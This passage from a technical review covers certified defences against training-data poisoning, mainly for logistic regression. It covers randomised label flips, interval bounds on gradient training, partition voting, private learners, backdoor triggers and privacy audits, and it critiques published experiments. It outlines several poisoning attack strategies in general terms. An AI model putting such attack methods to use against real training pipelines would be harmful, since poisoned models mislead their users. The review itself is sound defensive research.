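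Xie and colleagues certify individual predictions and extend the bound of Ma and colleagues on the attacker's expected cost. In their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR and a set of tweets, stricter privacy always improved the cost bound, but beyond a moderate level it weakened the certified predictions. The general condition above explains this weakening, since a smaller ε increases the factor 1/(2ε) but also requires more noise, which makes the vote closer. With two labels, a 99% majority at ε = 0.1 certifies 22 changes. If halving ε cuts the majority to 80%, the certificate covers only 13. The cost bound has no intermediate best ε because noise that ruins the model usually thwarts the attacker too.

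### Random flips of the training labels

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) randomizes the training labels. The method flips each label independently with some probability f before fitting, and predicts the class that the fitted classifier outputs most often over all possible random flips. An attacker who reverses k labels changes the distribution of only those k noisy labels.

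Reversing one label changes the probability of a given noisy value by a factor of at most (1 − f)/f. The scheme is therefore differentially private with respect to the labels, with ε = log((1 − f)/f). For f = 40%, ε is 0.41. If the leading label has 99% of the votes, group privacy then certifies the prediction against up to 9 reversed labels.

An exact calculation does much better, because group privacy treats every noisy outcome as if it were the worst one. Suppose the attacker reverses k labels. The outcomes that become more likely by the largest factor are those in which the random flips had already reversed all k of them, and these are very rare on clean data. The worst case for the defender is a classifier that gives the wrong answer on exactly the outcomes whose probability grows most, up to a total clean probability of 1%. Adding up the binomial probabilities of those outcomes shows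 that the wrong label stays below one half for up to 33 reversed labels instead of 9. For large k, the limit is approximately

k < z² f(1 − f)/(1 − 2f)²,

where z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the leading label's share (2.33 for 99%).

More noise therefore raises the number of flips certified for a given vote share, from one at f = 10% to about 134 at f = 45%. But more noise also makes the vote closer, and in the one-feature model the two effects cancel. The formula certifies about 73 flips both at f = 40%, where the vote is 3.5 standard deviations from a tie, and at f = 45%, where it is 1.7.

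The true limit for label flips is again 269. The certified number is lower because the certificate uses only the vote share, so it must also hold for a classifier that depends entirely on the k labels the attacker reverses. The classifier here weights all 1,000 labels equally.

Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its output for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can bound the vote share analytically instead of refitting the model thousands of times. Logistic regression has no such formula, so a defender would have to refit it for each sampled set of label flips and estimate the vote share from the results. Either way, the certificate assumes clean features, so it doesn't cover the high-leverage outliers that do the most damage to logistic regression.

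### Following every possible training run

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) analyses an existing training algorithm without adding randomness or voting. As the algorithm runs, the method computes an interval for each parameter that contains every value an attacker could have produced so far. The experiments use neural networks, but one step is simple enough to write out for logistic regression.

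Let θ^L and θ^U be the lower and upper ends of the intervals. For each training example:

1. The score y θ·x is smallest when every term y xⱼ θⱼ takes the smaller of its values at the two ends of the interval. Call this z^L, and the corresponding maximum z^U.
2. The probability that the model gives to the wrong label then lies between σ(−z^U) and σ(−z^L).
3. Multiplying this range by −y xⱼ gives a range for coordinate j of the gradient.

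Adding these ranges over a batch gives limits on the sum of the clean gradients. For each coordinate, the method then adds the k largest increases that a permitted change to an example could cause, and does the same downwards with the k largest decreases. Dividing by the batch size gives limits g^L and g^U on the average gradient. A gradient step of size s turns the intervals into

θ^L ← θ^L − s g^U and θ^U ← θ^U − s g^L.

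If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the method also has to clip the gradients, because otherwise g^L and g^U could be infinite. Logistic regression doesn't need clipping when the learner already limits the length of the features.

In the one-feature model, flipping one label changes the sum of the gradients by exactly 1. With all 1,000 examples in each batch and a step size of 1, the update is

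θ^L ← 0.9 θ^L − σ(θ^U) + 0.77 − k/1,000

θ^U ← 0.9 θ^U − σ(θ^L) + 0.77 + k/1,000,

where the factor 0.9 comes from the penalty. The table starts from a slope of zero and allows 10 flipped labels. Its third column gives the slopes that an attacker can really produce.

| Steps | Slope on clean data | True range with 10 flips | Computed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.26 to 0.28 | 0.26 to 0.28 |
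| 5 | 0.69 | 0.66 to 0.72 | 0.63 to 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.81 | 0.61 to 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.15 to 1.51 |
| 22 | 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.83 | below 0 to 1.70 |

After 22 steps the interval includes zero, so the method no longer certifies the sign of the slope, even though 10 flips can hardly change the slope. A gradient step uses θ twice, as the starting point and inside the gradient, and in a real training run both have the same value. If poisoning has made the slope too large, the gradient is also larger and pulls the slope back, so the gap between the poisoned and clean runs shrinks by about a third at each step. The interval update combines the lower end of the starting point with the gradient at the upper end, which no real run can do, so an existing gap grows by 11 to 15% at each step.

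A defender can limit this growth by stopping early. After 10 steps the slope is already close to its final value, and the intervals certify its sign against 40 flips but not 50. A stronger penalty also limits the growth. In this model the gap stops growing once Λ exceeds 0.25, the largest possible slope of the logistic function, but a penalty that strong also shrinks the fitted slope.

The bound is looser still for models with several features, because the k worst examples for one coordinate are usually not the k worst for another, and the method allows for both sets at once. Sosnin and colleagues also count poisoned examples per batch. If a data set of 1,000 examples contains 10 poisoned ones and each batch has 100 examples, the bound has to allow for 10 poisoned examples in every batch, as if the attacker controlled 10% of the data. For these reasons, they often need larger batches and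 fewer passes through the data than usual to get a useful certificate.

One experiment adapted an image network to detect a rare eye disease in retinal scans. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing the disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original network until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans, or 10%, of each batch. That is a far larger fraction than in the private-voting experiments, but here the attacker can't change the features, and the network starts from weights that the attacker never influenced.

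Training with the bounds typically took less than twice as long as ordinary training. On MNIST with flipped labels, Sosnin and colleagues found that their method certified more than the randomised smoothing of Rosenfeld and colleagues only when there were few flips. They also found that partition voting, using 3,000 models trained on 20 images each, was at least as good throughout.

Partition voting works with any deterministic learner, including logistic regression. Each training example belongs to one part of the data and affects only one vote, so altering k examples can narrow the leader's margin by at most 2k votes. In the one-feature model, each part can be as small as a single example. The vote is then 770 to 230, which certifies the prediction against up to 269 altered examples. With 20 features, each model needs many more examples to be useful, so there can be far fewer votes.

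*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026) presents a single framework for poisoning, certified unlearning and private prediction. Unlearning means removing the influence of particular training examples from a trained model, and private prediction means adding noise to a model's predictions instead of its training. The paper also replaces interval arithmetic with mixed-integer programming, a slower kind of optimisation that gives tighter bounds. In the one-feature model, any solver that treated the two appearances of θ as the same number would recover the true range. If the bounds show that a private prediction is stable around the actual training set, it needs less noise than the worst possible data set would require.

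### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data and also places a trigger, such as a small pattern, in the test input. A certificate for a fixed test input doesn't cover the trigger. The interval method can cover it by bounding the score over all permitted triggers and all reachable parameters, but the bound is only useful if the model can withstand the trigger even without poisoning. The retinal network could not, since its certified accuracy on clean training data fell below 50% when each pixel could change by up to 0.009.

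Another way to cover a trigger is randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the test input as well as to the training process. If the test-time noise keeps a permitted trigger from changing any label's probability by more than a factor of e^t, then k poisoned examples and the trigger together can change it by a factor of at most e^(kε + t). In the one-feature example, with ε = 0.1 and t = 1, the certificate would fall from 39 changes to 29 if the extra noise left the wrong label's share of the votes at 0.92%.

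Adding the exponents in this way gives a weaker certificate than necessary, for the same reason that group privacy did with flipped labels. A framework from 2026 avoids this loss by using privacy profiles. A randomised procedure's privacy profile gives the smallest valid δ for every ε, so it describes the procedure's protection much more fully than a single pair (ε, δ). The framework numerically combines the profiles of the training noise and the test noise into one certificate. Its experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 cover noisy gradient descent and partition voting, each with noise on the test input. Because the framework can reuse existing privacy analyses, it should also apply to logistic regression with output or objective perturbation.

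## Experiments with poisoned training data

An experiment tests particular attacks, so the damage it measures is only a lower bound on the worst case. It can refute a guarantee that is too strong, but no number of failed attacks can prove that a guarantee holds. Testing every attack is also infeasible, because an attacker who may change 10 of 317 examples can choose them in about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways, before deciding how to change them.

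The published experiments on logistic regression show that a few percent of poisoned data can do serious harm and that trimming or clipping stops some attacks, but they provide little evidence about the theorems. RoLR's simulation includes results that the published algorithm could not have produced, and most tests on private learners used so many poisoned examples that the privacy bound guaranteed almost nothing.

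### RoLR's simulation

Feng and colleagues drew a random θ* of length 1 and 1,000 clean examples, each with 20 independent normal features of variance 1. They added a little normal noise to θ*·x before drawing each clean label. They drew every feature of an outlier from the uniform distribution on [−10, 10] and gave the outlier the label opposite to the sign of θ*·x. The ratio r of outliers to clean examples ran from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, so outliers made up at most 54.5% of the data. They repeated the experiment ten times at each ratio.

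From r = 0.3 onward, the parameter error of ordinary logistic regression was around 1.3, worse than the zero vector's error of 1. At a reviewer's suggestion, Feng and colleagues also ran logistic regression after applying RoLR's length threshold. This reduced the error at small r, but by r = 0.5 the error was above 1. RoLR's error was still only about 0.5 at r = 0.8, where 44% of the data are outliers. With no outliers, the error was 0.06 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.13 for RoLR, a difference that Feng and colleagues call the price of robustness.

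In a second test, Feng and colleagues set the label to the sign of θ*·x plus noise and measured the error rate on 1,000 clean test examples. Ordinary logistic regression began to fail at r = 0.2, and its error rate reached 0.8. RoLR's error rate was around 0.4 as r approached 1, and it also failed at higher values of r. Feng and colleagues describe 0.4 as satisfactory, although random guessing would give an error rate of 0.5.

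### Why the results do not fit the algorithm

The reported errors on clean data are too small for the set-up. With features of variance 1 and a θ* of length 1, the typical error of maximum likelihood is about √(d/(0.2n)), where 0.2 is the average curvature of the loss. For d = 20 and n = 1,000 this is 0.32, and an error of 0.06 would require more than 25,000 examples. Without outliers, RoLR averages the vectors yx and rescales the result, which gives an error of about 0.33. By these estimates, RoLR's robustness barely increases the error on clean data, but the reported errors differ by a factor of two.

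The results with outliers depend on the threshold, which is 12.6 for features of variance 1. The outliers have a typical length of 26, and fewer than one in 400,000 is shorter than 12.6, so the threshold would remove practically all of them and leave clean data. But Feng and colleagues told the reviewers that it removed no examples, while the final paper says that it removed some large outliers. The table compares the reported errors with new calculations for the two extreme cases.

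| Method and outlier ratio | Reported error | Expected with T = 12.6 | Expected with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, r = 0 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| RoLR, r = 0 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Logistic regression after thresholding, r = 0.5 | above 1 | 0.32 | above 1 |
| RoLR, r = 0.8 | about 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |

No intermediate threshold explains both of the last two rows. Outliers with reversed labels shrink the logistic fit along θ*, and its error passes 1 roughly when the total score of all remaining examples under θ* becomes negative. RoLR adds up only the n smallest of these scores. If the total of all the scores is negative, the sum of the n smallest is negative too, and RoLR does no better than the zero vector. Apart from sampling error, RoLR should therefore fail no later than thresholded logistic regression, but in the published results it fails much later.

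One reviewer took RoLR to trim by absolute value, and that rule would fit the simulation results better. A rough calculation puts its error in this set-up at about 0.4 when r = 0.8, before sampling error. If the code used that rule, the simulation tested a different algorithm from the one in the theorem.

### Why large random outliers are an easy test

Even a faithful simulation of this kind would not test a worst-case claim, because its outliers point in random directions. An outlier of length 26 then has an average component of only 4.6 along θ*, and the components in other directions mostly cancel between outliers. The counterexample to RoLR's theorem uses outliers just under 12.6 long that all lie along θ*. Each has a component along θ* almost three times as large and still passes the threshold. This attack needs r = 3.2%, well below the smallest non-zero ratio in the simulation.

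The reviewer who asked about less conspicuous outliers similarly pointed out that outliers with very large features suit RoLR because they are the most likely to trigger the threshold. Feng and colleagues could not say whether RoLR would do better or worse on outliers with smaller features, and the simulation in the published paper uses only the range [−10, 10].

### Trimming the worst-fitting examples

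*Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (Cederberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents software for describing optimisation problems. One of its examples, trimmed logistic regression, has a simpler set-up and a clearer result. The method gives each training example a weight between 0 and 1, requires the weights to sum to a chosen number, and minimises the weighted logistic loss over the weights and θ together. Like the estimator of Awasthi and colleagues, it therefore drops the examples that fit worst.

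Cederberg and colleagues trained on 2,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, each with 784 pixel values and a constant feature. Ordinary logistic regression classified 99.1% of 2,000 test images correctly. After they flipped 20 training labels (1%), its accuracy fell to 89.3%, or about 214 errors instead of 18. The trimmed fit, which kept a total weight of 95%, gave all 20 corrupted images a weight of zero and reached 98.4%, or 32 errors.

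The damage is much larger than the earlier calculation for label flips might suggest. That calculation gave ordinary logistic regression a reasonable guarantee at 1%, but it assumed unlimited data, a parameter vector of length at most 1 and features equally spread in all directions. Here the model has 785 parameters for 2,000 examples, so it can easily fit a few wrong labels.

The example favours trimming in two ways. Zeros and ones are easy to tell apart, so an image with a flipped label stands out as a bad fit, and the method is allowed to drop 100 images, five times the number corrupted. The attacker changes only labels, so the example does not test trimming against outliers with extreme features. Because the optimisation problem is non-convex, the solver's success on this data set does not guarantee success on another.

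### Attacks on private learners

Ma and colleagues attacked logistic regression made differentially private by objective or output perturbation. Their method picks k training examples and adjusts their features step by step to reduce the attacker's expected cost J, keeping every feature vector within length 1 and leaving the labels unchanged. They tried two ways of picking the examples, and adjusted the features both with and without accounting for the privacy noise. The version that generally worked best accounted for the noise. It picked its examples by running a milder attack on the whole training set and keeping the k that moved furthest.

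Their main synthetic data set has 317 points in a disc of radius 1, with a diagonal line separating the two labels. The attacker has another 317 points in the same disc, whose labels follow a vertical line instead, and pursues one of three goals:

- **Label aversion** raises the average loss on the attacker's points.
- **Label targeting** lowers that loss, so that the model learns the vertical line.
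- **Parameter targeting** moves θ towards (2.6, 0), which is the noise-free fit to the attacker's points.

The learner used objective perturbation with ε = 0.1. The table gives the average outcome over the privacy noise.

| Goal | Quantity measured | k = 10 | k = 317 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label aversion | Average loss | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| Label targeting | Average loss | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Parameter targeting | Half the squared distance to the target | 3.43 | 1.20 |

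The zero vector, which ignores the features, has a loss of 0.69 on any set of points. After ten changes, or 3.2% of the data, the label-aversion attack had therefore still left the model no worse than the zero vector. Ma and colleagues also ran all the attacks with k from 20 to 100 in steps of 20, and found that the attacker's cost fell as k grew.

This agrees with the direction of the theorem but hardly tests the size of its bound. For a non-negative cost and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the cost to fall to 13.5% of its clean value when k = 20 and to 0.005% when k = 100. Most of the experiment therefore used settings in which the theorem rules out almost nothing.

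The same problem affects their test of weaker privacy, in which they fixed k at 100 and raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5. The attack became more effective, and they report that the cost approached the bound. But the bound was practically zero throughout, so this only means that the cost fell. A larger ε also means less noise, which lowers the cost for an attacker with a particular target for the learner, even if the data set stays the same. A test with k near 10 would have been more informative, because the bound would have fallen from 37% of the clean cost at ε = 0.1 to 0.7% at ε = 0.5.

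Ma and colleagues also used real data. One dataset has six measurements for each of 310 orthopaedic patients, and the model predicts whether a patient's vertebrae are abnormal. The attacker chose ten similar patients with abnormal vertebrae and tried to make the model classify them as normal. With ε = 0.1, the attack brought the average loss for the false labels below 0.69 under both kinds of noise, which Ma and colleagues count as success. Because the logistic loss is convex, an average below 0.69 implies that the average score favours the false label, but not that most of the models drawn by the private learner misclassify most of the ten patients.

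Another experiment, on the quality of red wine, used ridge regression with ε = 1 rather than logistic regression. By changing 100 of the 1,598 examples (6.3%), the attacker made it substantially easier to get the model to rate a poor wine highly.

### Resistance or noise

In all these tests, the attacks fell short of the bound. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may be loose because it does not account for how the learner works, or that the attacks may not be good enough.

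One of their measurements shows how much of the gap can come from the noise. They trained the private learner on the attacker's own 317 points, whose noise-free fit is exactly the target. The cost would be zero without noise, but with noise it was 2.12. In the same experiment, an attack that could move all the training points reduced the cost to 1.08. The noise-free fit to those poisoned points, (2.21, 0.04), has a cost of only 0.08, so nearly all of the 1.08 comes from noise.

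The learner cannot resist an attacker who can change all the points, but the noise still keeps the model away from the target, just as it would keep an honest user's model away from the truth. The theorem's bound in this case is about 10⁻¹⁴ times the clean cost. Almost all of the gap at k = 317 therefore comes from the noise, and better attacks could not close it.

At k = 10, neither explanation can be ruled out. The noise-free fit to the clean data, (1.86, 1.85), has a cost of 1.98. If the noise adds about 2, as it did on the attacker's points, the clean cost is around 4 and the theorem's bound is around 1.5, while the attack reached 3.43. The stability bound from the discussion of noise-free learners does not decide between the explanations, because it allows ten changes to move the fit by 2.0 and the target is 1.99 away.

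On the patient data, the noise from output perturbation may have been larger than the fitted parameters. The learner's penalty adds 5‖θ‖² to the total loss. The fitted θ cannot have a higher total than the zero vector, whose total is 310 × log 2, so the noise-free θ has a length of at most 6.6. At ε = 0.1, with the noise scale derived earlier, output perturbation adds a random vector of average length 12. A model with this much noise would misclassify many patients even without an attack.

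To separate resistance to poisoning from the effects of noise, an experiment would have to run the same attack on the same learner with and without noise, and report both versions' accuracy on clean data. Ma and colleagues report only the attacker's cost.

### Clipped and noisy gradients

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues came closer to such a comparison in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020). They trained models with noisy gradient descent and varied the clipping and the noise separately. Their logistic regression distinguished dresses from coats in 10,800 Fashion-MNIST images. They added up to 40% as many poisoned images as clean ones, so α was at most 28.6%, and measured the loss of accuracy relative to a model trained on clean data.

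At the highest level of random label flipping, ordinary training lost 2.8% of its accuracy. Clipping the gradients at length 4 reduced the accuracy loss to 1.1%, and adding noise as well increased it. The protection therefore came from clipping, which gives no privacy guarantee by itself. The noise in this test was also far too weak for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

A stronger attack from Steinhardt and colleagues reduced the ordinary model's accuracy by 17.8%. Clipping gradients at length 4 or more did not help, and clipping at length 2 increased the drop to 21.7%. Of the 4,320 poisoned images, 3,970 were copies of a single coat, and the rest were dresses of two kinds. Identical images have identical gradients, which add up without canceling even when each is clipped short, while the gradients of varied clean images partly cancel. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic because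 of the repetition. A person looking through the data would notice the repetition, but a certificate for the learner alone still has to cover such an attack.

They also tested targeted attacks, which try to change the prediction for one chosen test input. Here logistic regression sorted shopping records into 100 classes, and the attacker added poisoned records while the model was being retrained. With a single poisoned record, the attack succeeded for 46.6% of the targets under ordinary training and 9.3% when gradients were clipped to a maximum length of 0.1. When the attacker could use several records, the success rate stayed above 94% even with clipping, but the average number of records required rose from 1.1 to 5.4.

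Strong noise reduced the success rate of the attack with several records to 7.1%, but the model also lost 75% of its accuracy. Noise that stops the attack also ruins the model, a problem that was less clear in the experiments of Ma and colleagues.

### Privacy audits by poisoning

Poisoning attacks can also test the privacy parameter itself. If an attack with k poisoned examples changes the probability of some outcome by more than the factor e^(kε) that group privacy allows, the claimed ε is too small. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, turned this into a statistical procedure:

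1. Choose a clean training set, and a poisoned version that differs from it in k examples.
2. Train 500 models on each, and count how often a chosen test statistic exceeds a threshold.
3. Replace the two observed frequencies with cautious confidence limits p₀ and p₁, which make the difference between them look smaller.
4. Report log(p₀/p₁)/k as a lower limit on ε, at 99% confidence.

One study audited noisy gradient descent for logistic regression and small neural networks on three data sets. Ordinary backdoor attacks gave only weak lower bounds on ε because clipping shortens the large gradients that the attacks rely on. Without noise, ε is infinite, but such an attack on Fashion-MNIST showed only that it was at least 0.11.

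Their own attack does better by inserting copies of one example that lies along the direction where the clean features vary least. In logistic regression, clean gradients also vary little in that direction, so even a short poisoned gradient stands out. Most of the resulting lower limits on ε were within a factor of about 12 of the proven value. For example, the audit showed that ε was at least 0.46 for a small network trained on shopping records with a proven ε of 4.

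This limits how much a better privacy proof could improve a poisoning certificate. For a given increase in the attacker's success, the certified k is proportional to 1/ε. In the example, a perfect analysis could certify at most 8.7 times as many poisoned examples as the proven ε does. For output perturbation, Jagielski and colleagues proved that a version of their attack for regression comes within a small factor of the proven ε, so a better proof could improve that method's certificate only a little.

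An audit can't show that ε is small. In one series of experiments, networks were trained without noise, so no finite ε had been proved. When every model started from the same weights, the audit returned 4.54, the highest value possible with 500 trials. When the starting weights varied widely and the gradients were clipped at 0.5, the same attack returned only 0.03. A reader who mistook this for an estimate of ε would conclude that a learner with no proven privacy was nearly perfectly private, and would certify robustness to dozens of poisoned examples without justification.

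Later auditing methods are more general and need less computation. *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) describes Ma and colleagues' attack on logistic regression as a forerunner of its own method, and finds that a different poisoning attack works about as well as Jagielski and colleagues' attack on noisy gradient descent. According to *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), newer procedures need one or two training runs instead of hundreds. They still produce only lower bounds on ε, so they can't supply the upper bound that a poisoning certificate needs.

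### Attacks that limit a certificate from above

A successful attack on a prediction limits how many changes a valid certificate for that prediction can cover. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) searches for small sets of training labels that, when changed, reverse one prediction. It treats the training procedure as a black box, so the approach also applies to logistic regression. In one example with handwritten digits, relabelling two training images of a 0 as a 4 makes the classifier read a test image of a 0 as a 4. No valid certificate for that image can therefore cover more than one changed label. If a certificate covers one fewer change than an attack uses, it gives the exact number of changes the prediction can withstand.

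*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) tests attacks on regularised logistic regression that insert points numbering 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the training set. The data include Spambase, a standard collection for testing spam filters. The attack is allowed to use feature values that no real email could have, so the highest training loss it could reach is an upper limit for every realistic attack with the same budget. The loss the solver finds is a certificate for the training loss on this data set if it is the true optimum, but a stronger attack may exist if it is only a local optimum.

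## The accuracy cost of privacy noise

With enough data and a moderate ε, a differentially private logistic regression can be nearly as accurate as an ordinary one. But if the privacy guarantee is used to certify robustness to a fixed fraction of poisoned data, ε must shrink as the data set grows, and extra data no longer reduces the noise. For 20 features and a poisoned fraction of 1%, the noise vector is about 20 times as long as the fitted parameter vector.

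### Output perturbation

Chaudhuri and Monteleoni (2008), in *Privacy-preserving logistic regression*, gave the first analysis of both output and objective perturbation for this model. In output perturbation, the noise vector b has a density proportional to e^(−nΛε‖b‖/2). The vectors of length r form a sphere whose area grows as r^(d−1), so the length of b has a density proportional to r^(d−1) e^(−nΛεr/2). This is a gamma distribution with shape d and scale 2/(nΛε), and its mean is the product of the two:

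mean ‖b‖ = 2d/(nΛε).

The learner draws a length from this distribution, picks a direction at random and adds the resulting vector to the fit.

For d = 20, Λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the mean length of the noise is 4.0 at ε = 0.1 and 0.4 at ε = 1. The effect of this noise depends on the length of the fit. In the earlier setting of 20 normal features divided by 6.7, the clean fit with Λ = 0.01 has a length of about 2.0. The table gives new calculations for this case. Its last column is the share of test inputs for which the noisy and noise-free models predict the same label; chance alone would give 50%.

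| ε | Mean noise length | Same prediction as without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 65% |
| 0.01 | 40 | 52% |

### Objective perturbation

Objective perturbation draws a vector b with density proportional to e^(−ε′‖b‖/2), adds b·θ/n to the training objective and releases the minimiser. The value of ε′ is slightly smaller than ε, for a reason that appears in the third step of the privacy argument:

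1. At the released θ, the gradient of the perturbed objective is zero. For a given training set, this equation determines b, so each output corresponds to exactly one noise vector.
2. Replacing one example changes the b that produces a given θ by at most 2, because each example's gradient has length at most 1. The density of b therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε′.
3. The map from b to θ also stretches space by different amounts for the two training sets. The ratio of the two amounts is at most (1 + 1/(4nΛ))².

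The product of the two factors is at most e^ε if ε′ = ε − 2 log(1 + 1/(4nΛ)).

Chaudhuri and Monteleoni left out the third step and concluded that the method was ε-differentially private for every Λ. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) corrected this error. With n = 10,000, the correction is 0.005 when Λ = 0.01 but 6.5 when Λ = 0.000001. In the second case, a learner that is private at ε = 0.1 under the original theorem is proven private only at ε = 6.6. When the correction is at least ε, the corrected algorithm increases the penalty and sets ε′ to ε/2.

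Output perturbation scales its noise to the objective's smallest possible curvature, Λ. With objective perturbation, the curvature of the loss also limits how far the noise moves the fitted parameters. In the one-feature model from the previous sections, with 1,000 examples and Λ = 0.1, output perturbation with ε = 0.1 gives the slope the wrong sign with probability 0.92%. Under objective perturbation, the sign is wrong only if b/n exceeds 0.27, the size of the data's average gradient at a slope of zero. The probability of this is about 1 in 740,000, according to a new calculation.

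Better accuracy also means a better poisoning certificate. With noise inside the objective, group privacy guarantees that changing k examples multiplies the probability of a wrong sign by at most e^(0.1k), which keeps it below one half for up to 128 changed examples. Output perturbation and the noise-free stability bound both certify 39, and the true limit is 269. Noise inside the objective can therefore give a stronger certificate than the stability bound, although it does not make the noise-free fit more robust.

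### Published bounds on the loss

Chaudhuri and colleagues bound how far the noise raises the regularised training loss above its minimum. With probability at least 1 − β over the noise, the increase is at most

2d² log²(d/β) (¼ + Λ)/(Λ²n²ε²) for output perturbation, and

4d² log²(d/β)/(Λn²ε²) for objective perturbation.

The first bound is (¼ + Λ)/(2Λ) times the second, or 13 times for Λ = 0.01. The proof of the second bound uses ε where the algorithm uses ε′, so the correct bound is (ε/ε′)² times the stated one. This factor is close to 1 when nΛε is well above 1, but it has no upper limit because the algorithm accepts arbitrarily small positive ε′.

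Both bounds are very loose. For d = 20, n = 10,000, Λ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and β = 5%, they are 75 and 5.7, while the zero vector has a loss of 0.69. The average increase under output perturbation in the example above is about 0.12. Most of the gap comes from the factor of ¼, which allows for data whose curvature all lies in the direction of the noise, and from a cautious estimate of the noise length.

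To bound the expected loss on new data, Chaudhuri and colleagues compare the private model with any fixed parameter vector of length W. The private model's loss is at most g higher, with high probability, if n exceeds an unspecified constant times the largest of three terms:

| Term | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | W² log(1/β)/g² | W² log(1/β)/g² |
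| Noise | dW log(d/β)/(gε) | dW log(d/β)/(gε) |
| Method-specific | dW² log(d/β)/(g^1.5 ε) | W²/(gε) |

The sampling term is the same as for a learner without privacy. With W = 6.7 (the length of the true parameter vector after rescaling) and g = 0.05, the last term for output perturbation is 30 times the noise term. Ignoring constants, output perturbation then needs about 30 times as much data as objective perturbation whenever privacy, rather than sampling error, determines how much data is needed.

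The analysis of output perturbation assumes that the loss is differentiable and that its gradient changes gradually. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015) removes these conditions, which extends the method to more losses but makes no difference for logistic regression, because the logistic loss already satisfies them.

### Measured accuracy

Chaudhuri and Monteleoni tested output perturbation and objective perturbation on 17,500 simulated points with ten features. When a plane separated the two classes perfectly, ordinary logistic regression made practically no errors, while the error rate was 29.6% with output perturbation and 14.3% with objective perturbation. When they flipped some labels near the boundary, the error rates rose to 5.3% for ordinary logistic regression, 32.6% for output perturbation and 19.0% for objective perturbation.

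The results table does not list ε. The learning curves use ε = 0.1, but at that level the noise vector added by output perturbation would have a mean length of 1.4 and the fitted weight vector a length of about 4. This implies an error rate nearer 10% than 30% on the separable data. An ε of about 0.025 would roughly account for both private results.

Chaudhuri and colleagues used two real data sets. Adult contains census records of 45,220 people, with 105 features after processing, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. KDDCup99 contains network connections, some of which are attacks. They used 70,000 of these connections, with 119 features. A model that always predicts the more common label has an error rate of about 25% on Adult and 19% on KDDCup99. The table gives test error rates for logistic regression at ε = 0.1.

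| Λ | Adult, no noise | Adult, output | Adult, objective | KDD, no noise | KDD, output | KDD, objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 16.9% | 49.3% | 26.9% | 0.4% | 35.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.001 | 17.6% | 43.1% | 23.7% | 0.4% | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.003 | 19.0% | 31.6% | 21.6% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.01 | 23.2% | 24.0% | 23.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.03 | 24.8% | 24.6% | 24.8% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 5.9% |

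The noise-free columns show how much of the added error comes from the penalty and how much from the noise. Without privacy, the lowest error on Adult is 15.3%, at a Λ close to zero. Output perturbation does best at Λ = 0.01, where its error is 8.6 percentage points higher. The noise-free model with the same Λ is already 7.9 points worse, so the penalty accounts for most of the increase. A smaller penalty would fit the data better, but reducing Λ from 0.01 to 0.001 would increase the mean length of the noise from about 5 to about 50. Objective perturbation works with a smaller penalty. At its best Λ, its error is 6.3 points above the 15.3% achieved without privacy, with 3.6 points coming from the penalty and 2.7 from the noise.

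The published error of objective perturbation on Adult is implausibly high, at 82.5% for every penalty Λ of 0.0001 or less. The algorithm raises all these penalties to about 0.0002, which explains why the errors are identical but not why they are so high. Even a model made entirely of noise would average about 50% error, because the noise is symmetric, and the error at Λ = 0.0003 is only 26.9%.

The best figures in the table also leave out the accuracy lost by choosing Λ privately. Chaudhuri and colleagues picked the value with the lowest test error, and ε does not account for this use of the data. Their private alternative splits the data into m + 1 parts, trains a private model with a different Λ on each of the first m, counts each model's mistakes z on the last part, and selects a model with probability proportional to e^(−εz/2). With five values of Λ, each model trains on a sixth of the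 data, so for a given Λ the noise vector in output perturbation is six times as long. The selected model may also make more mistakes than the best one, and at ε = 0.1 the guarantee limits the difference to 92 with 95% confidence. Chaudhuri and colleagues considered Adult too small for this procedure and used it only on KDDCup99.

### What it costs to certify a fraction

The bound of Ma and colleagues can turn these error rates into poisoning certificates if the defender fixes Λ in advance. On Adult, objective perturbation has an error of 21.6%, and k changed examples can multiply it by up to e^(0.1k). This limit passes 25% at k = 2, so the bound guarantees a better result than always predicting the more common label only if the attacker changes at most one record. On KDDCup99, the error starts at 1.1%, and the guarantee holds for up to 28 changes, or 0.04% of the training examples.

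Certifying a fraction α requires ε to be about 1/(αn), which limits the growth in the attacker's success to a factor of e. With this ε, the mean noise length of output perturbation becomes

2d/(nΛε) = 2dα/Λ.

The number of examples cancels out, so for d = 20, Λ = 0.01 and α = 1%, the noise has length 40 whether the training set has ten thousand examples or ten million. Without noise, poisoning moves the same regularised model by at most 2α/Λ = 2. Noise of length 40 leaves the model's predictions close to random, as the first table shows for n = 10,000.

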